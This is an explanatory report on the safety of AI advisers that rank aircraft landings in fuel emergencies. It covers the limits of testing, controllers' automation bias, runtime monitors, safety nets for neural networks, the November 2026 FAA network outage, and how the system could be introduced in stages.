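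Wrong fuel figures are harder to test for, because nobody has measured how often they occur or how large the errors are. In Shanghai in 2011, one crew claimed to have four minutes of fuel left and had 42. Testers could increase the error until the recommended order became unsafe, then report the size of that error instead of inventing a probability. Aircraft E had one minute of fuel to spare and burned 40 kg a minute, so its plan fails if the adviser overestimates its fuel by more than 40 kg. A regulator can then ask whether the fuel data are accurate to within 40 kg, which engineers can check on ordinary flights.

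Testers should also combine these problems, since a storm could easily cause all of them at once. For example, a crew that is slow to answer on a busy channel may also have a fuel figure that is ten minutes old.

### One storm, many emergencies

Fuel emergencies can happen close together because they can share causes. The crews who declared emergencies on the way to Valencia in 2012 had waited in the same storms and chosen the same alternate airport. If 12 fuel emergencies a year happened independently and at random times, two would fall within an hour of each other only about once in 60 years.

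Ignoring these links can make a system look much safer than it is, as the example with the blocked runway and the out-of-date fuel figure shows. Each problem affected one landing queue in 1,000, and treating them as independent gave a one-in-a-million chance of both. But if both happen only in storms, which affect 1% of queues, and each independently affects a tenth of those queues, the chance of both is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. Each problem is still as common as before, but the original estimate of the adviser's failure rate would be 100 times too low.

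Links between emergencies also reduce the value of a large test. Suppose 30,000 simulated emergencies come from 300 storms, with 100 in each. If a fault in the adviser appears only in a certain kind of storm but affects every emergency in it, testing one emergency per storm would reveal the fault as well as testing all 100. The testers have therefore run only 300 independent tests, and a clean record rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao warn more generally that software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests even when its failure rate is unacceptably high, and that assuming the tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

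A better simulator would generate storms and let each one produce its own emergencies. Wind would close a runway, so aircraft would hold for longer and burn more fuel. The same storm could also delay the data reaching the adviser. Testers should also include causes unrelated to weather, such as a failure like the one that grounded American flights in November 2026.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

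Since no test can include every storm, the adviser needs a way to detect that it is outside its operating conditions. Checking each condition against its limit is simple, but a situation can be within every limit and still be new.

Comparing the situation with recorded data catches more of these cases, but the result depends on how engineers draw the boundary around the data. Suppose the records include 12 aircraft in light winds and three aircraft in strong winds, but nothing in between. A single straight-edged boundary around all the data would also include eight aircraft in a moderate wind, a situation the system has never encountered. Keane and colleagues suggest drawing a separate boundary around each cluster of similar data. Christensen and colleagues propose scoring a situation by its closeness to recorded ones, which also avoids the problem. They chose not to use a neural network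 as the detector, partly because it would need its own safety evidence and operating conditions.

The adviser could also compare its predictions with what happens. If the last five aircraft all landed 90 seconds later than it predicted, something has changed, even if every input looks normal. This check needs no list of possible causes, but it is slow. Five landings two minutes apart take at least eight minutes, and E had only five minutes of fuel above its reserve.

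None of these methods would reliably catch a wrong figure that looks ordinary. If the adviser receives a fuel figure of 900 kg for an aircraft that has 300 kg left, nothing in the data looks unusual.

A detector also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose it checks the queue 1,000 times a day and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary situations. It would raise ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps three unfamiliar storms. Controllers would soon learn to ignore it. Developers can measure the false alarm rate within a week, but there are too few unfamiliar storms to measure how often the detector misses one, just as there are too few to test the adviser.

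Keane and colleagues suggest that a warning from the twin could eventually prompt an AI agent to hand back control. But if an adviser withdrew halfway through a storm, controllers would have to rebuild the landing order when they were busiest. Running the same checks an hour ahead, using the weather forecast and expected traffic, would be more useful because controllers would know before the queue formed that they would have to manage it themselves.

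## Can a controller catch a bad recommendation in time?

Nobody can run enough tests to show that an AI adviser is safe in rare emergencies. A supplier who argues that this doesn't matter, because a controller always makes the final decision, is relying on controllers to reject most of the bad recommendations.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone needs to oversee an AI system. The right information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to step in, and there must still be something useful they can do. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these conditions, people can end up with "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

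### Ninety seconds to disagree

In the earlier hazard example, aircraft E has 300 kg of fuel left, but the adviser uses an old figure of 900 kg and puts E eighth in the queue. Suppose E burns 40 kg a minute and needs five minutes to reach the runway. To move E forward, the controller must give new instructions to six aircraft.

| | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Until E's tanks are empty | 7:30 |
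| Flying to the runway | 5:00 |
| Radio calls to six aircraft | 1:00 |
| Left for everything else | 1:30 |

In those 90 seconds the controller has to notice that something is wrong, find out why and form another plan. Noticing is probably the hardest part, because the screen shows 900 kg and the order looks sensible. A controller who feels uneasy must work out whether the adviser has a wrong figure or the aircraft ahead of E are even shorter of fuel. Asking E's crew would settle it, but they may be slow to answer, and other pilots are calling on the same frequency.

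The new plan only has to be good enough. If the controller learns that E has seven minutes of fuel, moving it to the front of the queue will do, provided that no other aircraft is as short of fuel. Even so, rejecting the recommendation takes several steps under pressure, while accepting it may take one click.

### When a reliable tool fails

Researchers have tested how controllers cope with faulty tools, though the tools dealt with conflicts between aircraft in flight, not landing order. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of a future system where pilots shared responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers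 with no aid.

This result counts against the supplier's assumption that a person checking a machine will do at least as well as the person alone. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) also found that controllers detected conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid, and that their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. There was slight evidence that an aid that missed conflicts did more harm than one that raised false alarms.

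An adviser would do more of the controller's thinking than a warning tool does. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. A pooled analysis of many experiments found that systems that took over more of a person's work improved routine performance more, but people coped worse when those systems failed. People also lost some situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening around them. That loss was statistically significant but weak, so it may not fully explain why they coped worse.

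Wickens also describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After several sessions of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have solved one conflict by sending the aircraft towards other traffic. The error resembles the earlier case of the five jets, where moving one to the front caused an emergency for two others.

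Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, so they could compare heights directly. They coped much better with the first failure than the others and answered questions about the traffic more accurately. The display helped because it let them check the recommendation against the traffic itself.

Extra information can also mislead. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) studied failure detection in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, using a simulation with 192 participants. Participants had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses, a tool that resolved conflicts for them, or both. The automation failed once for each participant. The last column compares how often participants missed the failure with the miss rate in the group that had only the resolving tool.

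| Tools provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting kept working, a large difference for somebody with 90 seconds. When the highlighting failed, they seem to have neglected aircraft that were not highlighted.

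An adviser's designers might add a display that highlights every aircraft short of fuel, so that the controller can check the landing order against it. The display would have to get its fuel figures from a different source than the ranking does, such as the crew's latest radio report. If both used the same figure, both would be wrong about E.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Some of the clearest numbers on it come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

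| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group of radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These results may not apply to controllers, and a real product would hopefully be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But a lower error rate would not necessarily make each error easier to catch, since people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

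Researchers at Ohio State University gave AI predictions about patients to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that the participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and that lack of effort was not the reason. Telling controllers to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to be enough. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, the researchers recommend testing people and algorithm together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions.

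A second controller may help less than expected. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, reviews flight simulator experiments in which two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias, as did explaining it to them and encouraging them to verify what the system showed.

Controllers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, often because earlier warnings were false. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two British operations rooms and talked to instructors and 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool predicted for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew when to be wary of it.

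Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers know where it is weak. Controllers learn this from daily use and from colleagues on the same shift. This is a good argument for tools that deal with routine traffic, but it does not extend easily to competing emergencies. A controller who meets one such case in a career will not have enough experience of them to learn when the tool's advice is wrong, and neither will their colleagues.

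Controllers' preferences may even mislead designers. In workshops for SafeOPS, a European project on predicting go-arounds, controllers accepted that a program would miss some go-arounds if its predictions had 90% confidence. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that the project's coordinator thought this made operational sense, and it does, because false alarms waste runway time. But a program tuned this way would often give no warning before a go-around, and Bowden and colleagues' participants did worst when a tool they relied on failed to highlight a problem.

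### Multiplying the two chances

The chance that a bad recommendation gets past the controller is

P(adviser is wrong) × P(controller misses it, given that the adviser is wrong)

Suppose that on ordinary days the adviser is wrong in 1 case in 1,000 and the controller catches 70% of its errors. Suppose also that in emergencies the adviser is wrong in 1 case in 20 and the controller catches only 30% of its errors.

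| | Ordinary cases | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Controller misses the error | 70% caught, 30% missed | 30% caught, 70% missed |
| Bad recommendations that get through | 3 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 100 |

In an emergency, the adviser is 50 times more likely to be wrong, and the controller also gets worse at checking its recommendations. Together, these make a bad recommendation nearly 120 times more likely to get past the controller. Even if only one case in 100 is an emergency, emergencies produce more than half of the errors that get through.

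A supplier could hide this unintentionally. If it measured the adviser's error rate in simulated emergencies but took the controllers' 70% catch rate from quiet mornings, it would report that 1.5 in every 100 recommendations are bad and go uncaught, less than half the true figure. The two rates are linked, because a storm that causes the adviser to make more errors also leaves the controller less time to check its recommendations.

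Misses can also share a cause within a single emergency. Suppose half of the adviser's errors come from wrong fuel figures that the controller also sees, and the controller catches only 5% of these. The controller catches 55% of the other half, which are easier to see, so the average is still 30%. If a second controller with the same success rates checked each recommendation, and the two controllers' misses were independent overall, 49% of errors would get past both. The actual share would be at least 55%, because both controllers see the same wrong fuel figures.

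These rates are invented, but they show how demanding the earlier safety target was. In the hazard example, the limit was about one uncaught dangerous recommendation in 6,500 risky situations. If every wrong recommendation in an emergency were dangerous, a rate of 3.5 in 100 would be more than 200 times that limit.

Deciding whether to switch off the adviser also requires knowing how often controllers make mistakes without it. If controllers working alone would choose a dangerous order in ten emergencies out of 100, 3.5 is a large improvement, but if they would do so in only one, the adviser makes things worse.

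The comparison should also count good recommendations that the controller rejects. In 100 emergencies, the adviser would be wrong five times, and the controller would catch 1.5 of those errors on average. A controller who also rejected one good recommendation in ten would discard 9.5 good landing orders. Most of the replacements would probably be safe, since there is usually more than one acceptable order, but counting only the errors caught would overstate the benefit of the controller's intervention.

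### Explanations and advice in the controller's own style

Advice can be easier to judge when it resembles what the controller would have done. The European MAHALO project tested this with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, though the researchers had to discard two controllers' results. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues first recorded how each controller solved 36 conflicts between pairs of aircraft. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that recommended a change of heading in each of 18 short runs.

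Some of the advice copied the controller's own habits, some copied the group's, and some came from an optimising program that ignored both. The researchers also explained the advice at three levels of detail. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

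In one of the two Swedish scenarios, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimised advice to both. This is probably because the optimising program targeted a gap of around seven miles in Italy but more than ten in Sweden, which was wider than most controllers there would have chosen. In general, controllers responded better to optimised advice when its gap was close to the one they preferred.

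More explanation had no significant overall effect, and where it changed anything, it tended to make controllers less favourable towards the advice. Westin and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because they argue that an explanation should help the controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean rejecting it. The trial measured responses to advice that was meant to work, so it does not show how often controllers would catch a dangerous recommendation.

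Personal advice is also less useful as a safeguard when it copies a controller's own mistake, because the controller would find it easy to accept. Personal models can also be hard to train. Most MAHALO controllers varied in how they solved the same conflict, and the researchers had too little data to train stable models, so they built them from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

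The most useful explanation of a landing order may be the age of the data behind it. A message that E can safely wait for seven other landings would be clear and definite but wrong. "900 kg, 15 minutes ago", next to a burn rate of 40 kg a minute, would let the controller see that 600 kg has probably been burned since. The display should show the fuel figure, its age and the burn rate for every aircraft, because the adviser cannot identify which figure is wrong.

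Designers also have to decide what happens if the controller does nothing. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes for the digital assistant in CODA, another European project. In the first, the assistant only informs the controller. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in the third, it starts the task unless the controller vetoes it. The assistant can change mode according to traffic, workload and signs of the controller's mental state, such as brain activity.

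Letting the assistant act unless the controller vetoes it saves time, but an overloaded controller then approves everything by default. CODA avoids the worst consequences by limiting the assistant to non-critical tasks and leaving separation and conflicts to the controller. Waiting for confirmation is safer for an adviser that ranks emergencies, but if the adviser is right that E needs to move forward and the controller is too busy to confirm, E stays where it is.

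Approach controllers seem to want this kind of limit. In workshops for TADA, a European project to build an assistant that helps them achieve the planned arrival sequence, they said decision support was the highest level of automation they would prefer in their present jobs, according to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*. That is good evidence of what they would accept, but weak evidence of how many errors they would catch.

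### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his radar. He was busy with a late arrival at Friedrichshafen and could not reach the tower there by phone. Meanwhile, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen.

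Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger on their screens but could not reach him by phone. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

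German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

There are good reasons for the rule that crews follow TCAS over the controller, but few of them apply to an adviser. TCAS acts in the last half-minute or so, measures the other aircraft's position directly and coordinates with that aircraft's equipment. An adviser would work minutes ahead, using fuel figures supplied by others. The crew should therefore follow the controller on landing order, whatever the adviser recommends.

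The danger of two competing instructions could return if an airline dispatcher can see the adviser's proposed order. The dispatcher might message E's crew that they are next to land just after the controller has rejected that order. The crew might then slow down or turn early, expecting an instruction that never comes. The simplest way to prevent this is to show proposed orders only on the controller's screen until the controller approves them.

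### Keeping the ability to work without it

A controller can reject a recommendation only by putting another plan in its place, and that takes practice. Wickens lists "de-skilling", the decline of manual skills that automation has replaced, among the reasons people cope badly when a system fails. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do* makes a similar point about recommendations in general. They often improve decisions while they are available, but people who have grown used to them have trouble when they face a case without one. If a system arranged every queue, controllers would lose the daily practice they need for when it stops giving advice in a storm.

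Practised controllers can manage an emergency without a precedent, as they showed when they cleared American airspace on 11 September 2001. At about 9:45 that morning Ben Sliney, on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Controllers found airports for about 4,500 aircraft, rearranged queues and renegotiated handovers with neighbouring controllers, and all the aircraft landed without incident. Canada took more than 200 flights arriving from overseas.

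No program trained on past traffic would have had a similar day to learn from. But controllers had advantages that day that they lack in a fuel emergency. The weather was good over much of the country, hundreds of airports were open, and most aircraft had fuel to spare, so a poor choice of airport or landing order rarely put anyone in danger. The day is good evidence for keeping people able to run the system by hand, but much weaker evidence that they could correct a bad landing order in 90 seconds.

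Regular shifts without the adviser would maintain some of this skill, though they would add a little delay. Simulator sessions could cover the rest. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) used a pattern that would suit such training, although they were studying how controllers' brain activity relates to their performance. Twenty professional controllers worked for eight minutes with advanced tools, eight without them, and eight with the tools back but faulty. In the last part, one tool marked conflicts as resolved when it had not resolved them.

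The same kind of session could measure how often controllers catch a bad recommendation. This is much easier than measuring the adviser's failure rate, because testers can plant as many errors as they like. If controllers caught 30 errors out of 100, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 22% and 40%. However, each controller provides only one realistic result, because after the first planted error they know that the adviser can fail and watch it more closely. Getting 100 realistic results would therefore require 100 controllers who did not know what the exercise was for.

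### Who answers for the decision?

Controllers are responsible for the instructions they give, whether or not a program suggested them. But an inquiry might treat a controller who followed bad advice more leniently than one who wrongly overruled the program. The controller who followed the advice can say that the approved system recommended it, while the one who overruled it has to explain why they thought they knew better. A controller who expects this has a reason to accept doubtful advice.

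The aftermath of the Überlingen collision shows how badly blame can be misdirected. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court found four managers at the air traffic company guilty of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. The controller had given the wrong instruction, but his employer had tolerated a single controller handling the night's traffic and had let the maintenance go ahead.

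Under EU rules on reporting incidents, front-line staff should not face punishment for decisions in keeping with their training and experience unless they were grossly negligent, though national criminal law still applies. When an AI adviser is involved, it is difficult to decide what a controller could reasonably have noticed. Investigators would need a record of what was on the screen, how old each fuel figure was and how long the controller had to respond. They could then put other controllers in the same position, without warning them, and see how many accepted the recommendation.

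If most other controllers missed the same error, punishing the original controller would not make the next error easier to catch. The responsibility would lie mainly with the air traffic service that approved the display and the staffing, and with the supplier if it had overstated what the AI adviser could do. Holding the service responsible would also discourage it from overstating how many errors its controllers catch. If it wins approval by claiming that they catch nine in ten, it should have to answer for that claim when they catch only three in ten.

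## What would limit the harm from a bad recommendation?

Testing cannot show that an adviser is safe in rare emergencies, and a busy controller may not notice when it is wrong. An air traffic service can still design the system so that a bad recommendation does less damage, without proving that the learned model is correct.

### A second program that checks the first

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks each recommendation before the controller sees it and blocks any that break a stated rule. Because it only has to detect certain bad landing orders, not find a good one, engineers can write it as ordinary code and trace every line to a requirement.

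In the scheduling example, five aircraft had to land at least two minutes apart, and E had to land by minute 5 to keep its final reserve. Suppose the adviser proposes landing them in order of arrival, which puts E last at minute 8. The monitor makes four checks.

| Check | What the monitor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The age of each position and fuel figure with the limit for it | Pass |
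| Runway | The planned landing times with the tower's record of open runways | Pass |
| Separation | The gap between each pair of aircraft with the minimum for their types | Pass |
| Fuel | Each planned landing time with that aircraft's fuel deadline | Fail: E is 3 minutes late |

The monitor blocks the order and has to show the controller why, because the word "rejected" alone would only add to the workload. A better message would be "E lands 3 minutes after its fuel deadline", followed by a replacement order from a fixed rule. One simple rule gives the aircraft with the earliest deadline the first slot it can reach, then fills the other slots in order of arrival. Here it produces A, B, E, C, D, the same order as the optimising program.

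The monitor should block a recommendation that lands an aircraft after its deadline only if another landing order would meet every deadline. When the queue is short, it can check this by trying every order. If no order meets every deadline, as with C, D and E, it should let the recommendation through with a warning that names the aircraft due to land below its reserve. Otherwise the controller would see only rejections in the hardest cases. The monitor should still block an order that would run an aircraft out of fuel if another order would get every aircraft down.

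The monitor should never block the controller's own instructions, because enforcing the usual separation would prevent the controller from reducing it in an emergency.

### What the monitor has to trust

The monitor can make its own rough estimate of landing times from radar distance and a standard speed. An aircraft with 25 miles left to fly at an average of 180 knots needs more than eight minutes, so the monitor could reject a plan that has it landing in six. If the monitor used the adviser's predicted landing times instead, it would pass any order that rested on a wrong prediction.

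Rough estimates need a safety margin, but too large a margin makes the monitor block good landing orders. If the monitor required every aircraft to land at least 90 seconds before its fuel deadline, it would reject all 120 possible orders in the example, because E cannot land before minute 4, which is less than 90 seconds before its deadline.

The monitor can identify an old fuel figure by its time stamp and subtract the fuel burned since then. It can also flag a figure higher than the previous one, since airliners do not refuel in flight. But a recent, plausible figure that is wrong will pass every check.

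This weakness greatly reduces the monitor's value. In the earlier invented example, the adviser was wrong in 5 emergencies out of 100, half of its errors came from wrong fuel figures, and the controller missed 3.5 of the 5. A monitor that blocked every error except those caused by wrong fuel figures would cut the 3.5 to about 2.4. That is a reduction of only a third, although the monitor would block half of the adviser's errors, because the controller had a fair chance of catching those errors anyway. A second source of fuel data, such as an automatic reading from the aircraft to compare with the crew's report, would probably help more than another rule.

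Some bad orders break no rule. The monitor would let E land two minutes behind B, although a burst tyre on B would leave E without a runway. It would also approve a plan that left out Manchester if its data wrongly showed Manchester as closed. The display should therefore not put a green tick beside orders that pass, because a busy controller could easily take it to mean the order is good.

### Correcting a neural network's known mistakes

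A "safety net" is a list of the situations in which a neural network gives the wrong answer, stored with the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system. It cites a review that found no single method of certifying machine learning, including runtime monitoring, is enough at every level of risk.

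ACAS X chooses its instructions from a table that scores each possible instruction in each situation. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GB of memory, but the latest versions of one common flight management computer have only 512 MB. A neural network can learn the table and take up much less space, but it gets some scores wrong, and a wrong score could lead the system to instruct a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

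The researchers trained networks on the whole table, then compared the networks' answers with the table's for every entry. They stored each disagreement in a small table of exceptions. The software checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't there. The combined system therefore gives the same answer as the full table for every entry.

| | Turning left or right | Climbing or descending |
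|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

Both systems would fit on current equipment, and each responds in less than a thousandth of a second. A more accurate network makes the table of exceptions smaller but does not make the system safer, because with more memory the table would correct every error made by even a poor network. The developers therefore don't have to estimate how well the network handles new situations, because it has already been given every situation.

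The safety net works only if somebody already has a complete table of right answers and can check every entry. If the table contains a bad instruction, the safety net preserves it. Real encounters also fall between the table's entries, so the software rounds each one to the nearest entry, and the guarantee does not cover the rounding error. Damour and colleagues, who introduced safety nets in 2021, covered the gaps between entries, but only for two fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter.

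Christensen and colleagues say their versions are much simpler than the real system. The version for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at about 118 knots. They estimate that each part of a full-scale version would have about 1.2 billion situations instead of about 54,000.

A table covering every possible landing queue would be far larger. Suppose it described each aircraft by only its time from the runway (20 possible values), its fuel deadline (20) and its wake category (3). That gives 1,200 combinations for one aircraft and about 4 × 10²⁴ for eight. Treating queues that differ only in the aircraft's names as the same reduces this to about 10²⁰. A computer checking a billion queues every second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all.

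A safety net would also address the wrong problem, because a program can compare every possible landing order in a short queue directly and doesn't need a compressed table. Machine learning is more useful for predicting landing times, but nobody can list the correct times for every future gust of wind.

Developers could list the kinds of storm in which testers found that the adviser performed badly, and have the software use a simple rule in those storms instead. This would protect only against the failures that testers had found.

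### The network failure of 13 November 2026

A monitor and a safety net depend on the adviser running and receiving data. On 13 November 2026, radar and radio links at American en route centres became unreliable at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* reports that the FAA halted departures nationwide about 18 minutes later and let them resume at 8:15 p.m.

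The trouble began with the router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas, described earlier. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford's testimony that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and "ultimately forced it through", unaware of the fault in the fibre-optic line. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. This disrupted 17 of the 22 en route centres and several approach control facilities.

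The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, told the Associated Press that it believes the device worked as the installer had configured it. Both could be right, and the FAA's findings are still preliminary. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, requested an independent investigation of how the contractor managed the network.

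Air Space Intelligence, the maker of SMART, said that its product had not caused the ground stop, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Duffy Lied'* (2026) quotes Duffy as saying that SMART "is not even plugged in". That claim is hard to reconcile with the national expansion the FAA had announced that week, but nothing in the technical findings suggests that SMART caused the ground stop.

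### How controllers got everybody down

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. The analytics firm Cirium had counted 827 diversions by 7:05 p.m., with 670 flights returning to their departure airports and 157 landing elsewhere. No fuel emergency from that day appears in public accounts, but there may have been some, since a crew that lands safely with 25 minutes of fuel rarely makes the news.

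It probably helped that a flight that turns back soon after take-off still has most of its fuel, and that few new aircraft were joining the queues because the FAA had stopped departures. Space on the ground was tighter. In *CEO of Airlines for America* (Davis, 2026), the head of the airlines' trade association describes airports that could not take more aircraft because their taxiways and runways were full.

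Controllers' radar and radio cut in and out but never failed everywhere at once. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, explains in KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026) that when a radio frequency becomes unreliable, controllers look for a nearby controller whose frequency can still reach the aircraft and move the crew to that frequency.

Unreliable data could be worse for an adviser than no data. If E's position kept vanishing and returning, the adviser might move E in and out of the queue every few seconds, and each new order would look complete. The monitor should withdraw the adviser's landing order when this starts and allow another only after the data have been steady for several minutes.

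A second copy of the adviser would not be enough if both copies used the same network. The failure on 13 November at times affected controllers' main and backup lines. Two months earlier, a severed cable in New Jersey had knocked out the main and backup circuits at a radar facility, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that, after an outage at Dallas in 2025, the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

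### A fallback that works without the network

If the adviser fails, controllers should be able to carry on with only a radio and a list showing the last landing order they approved and each aircraft's fuel deadline as a clock time. "Aircraft E by 14:05" stays correct after the network fails, as long as E burns fuel at the expected rate, whereas "five minutes left" is wrong a minute later. The adviser could save the list to each controller's position every minute, or print it.

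Controllers would have to ask any crew not on the list for the latest time it could land. At ten seconds for each question and answer, asking 12 crews would take two minutes.

Controllers could then apply the monitor's rule by hand, giving the aircraft with the earliest deadline the first slot it can reach. This works when only E is short of fuel. When D must also land by minute 5, the two deadlines tie, and the rule works only if the controller places D first, at minute 3, and E at minute 5. If E goes first, at minute 4, D has to wait until minute 6 and misses its deadline. Controllers would need practice to spot such ties quickly.

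Working by hand is also slower. In 2025 a fault at Denver forced controllers to hand flights over manually, and The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom* reports that delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes. Flights still on the ground can wait that long, but most aircraft already in a hold could not.

An adviser that helps a runway land more aircraft could therefore be more dangerous when it fails. In Maru's tests on Paris-Orly traffic, the learned program landed 47 aircraft in the busiest hour, compared with 34 under first come, first served. Suppose an airport accepted 47 arrivals for an hour and the adviser failed at the start. If controllers did no better than first come, first served, the last aircraft would land about 23 minutes late, but the example jet in the first section could hold for only six minutes.

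Traffic managers can avoid this by accepting no more flights than controllers could land without the adviser, at least when storms are likely. Airlines would dislike the limit, because they would probably want an adviser mainly for the extra landings.

Instructors should rehearse the adviser's failure by switching it off without warning during a simulated storm. They could time how long controllers take to produce a landing order that meets every deadline. If they take six minutes, an aircraft like E, with five minutes of fuel above its reserve, would already be in an emergency.

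### Introducing the adviser in stages

A service could first run the adviser without showing controllers its advice, then show them the advice in routine traffic, and only later use it in emergencies. The thresholds below are examples, and each service should set its own before the first stage begins.

| Stage | What controllers see | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Nothing | Predicted landing times are within 60 seconds for 99% of flights, including in bad weather |
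| Routine traffic | A landing order, until a crew declares minimum fuel or an emergency | Controllers catch at least 90% of errors planted in simulator sessions |
| Emergencies | A landing order at all times | None: the service keeps the adviser under review |

The adviser must meet the first stage's 99% target separately in bad weather. Over 90 days, an airport with 500 arrivals a day would check 45,000 predictions, so the target would allow 450 misses. If 1% of flights arrived in storms, the adviser could be wrong about every one of them and still pass. Reviewers should also compare the adviser's order with the controllers' in any emergency, without knowing which is which.

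During the second stage, the recommended landing order would disappear when a crew reported a fuel problem, but the fuel deadlines would stay on the screen. Controllers would lose the recommendation at a busy moment but still have the information they need to decide the order themselves. They would also know in advance that this would happen, unlike controllers whose system stopped giving advice unexpectedly.

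Each controller gives only one realistic result, so to be 95% confident that controllers catch at least 90% of errors, the service would need to test 29 controllers with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

Good results in routine traffic are weak evidence of how the system will perform in emergencies, so the third stage should start with the easier ones. If one aircraft is short of fuel and all the others have plenty, the right order is usually obvious and the controller can easily judge the advice. The service could add competing emergencies later, but it would have to base that decision on the safety argument and simulations, since real cases are too rare to provide enough evidence.

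The router installations show that a short run of successes proves little. The Los Angeles Times reports that technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble. If each installation had carried a 4% chance of failure, all 68 would still have succeeded about one time in 16.

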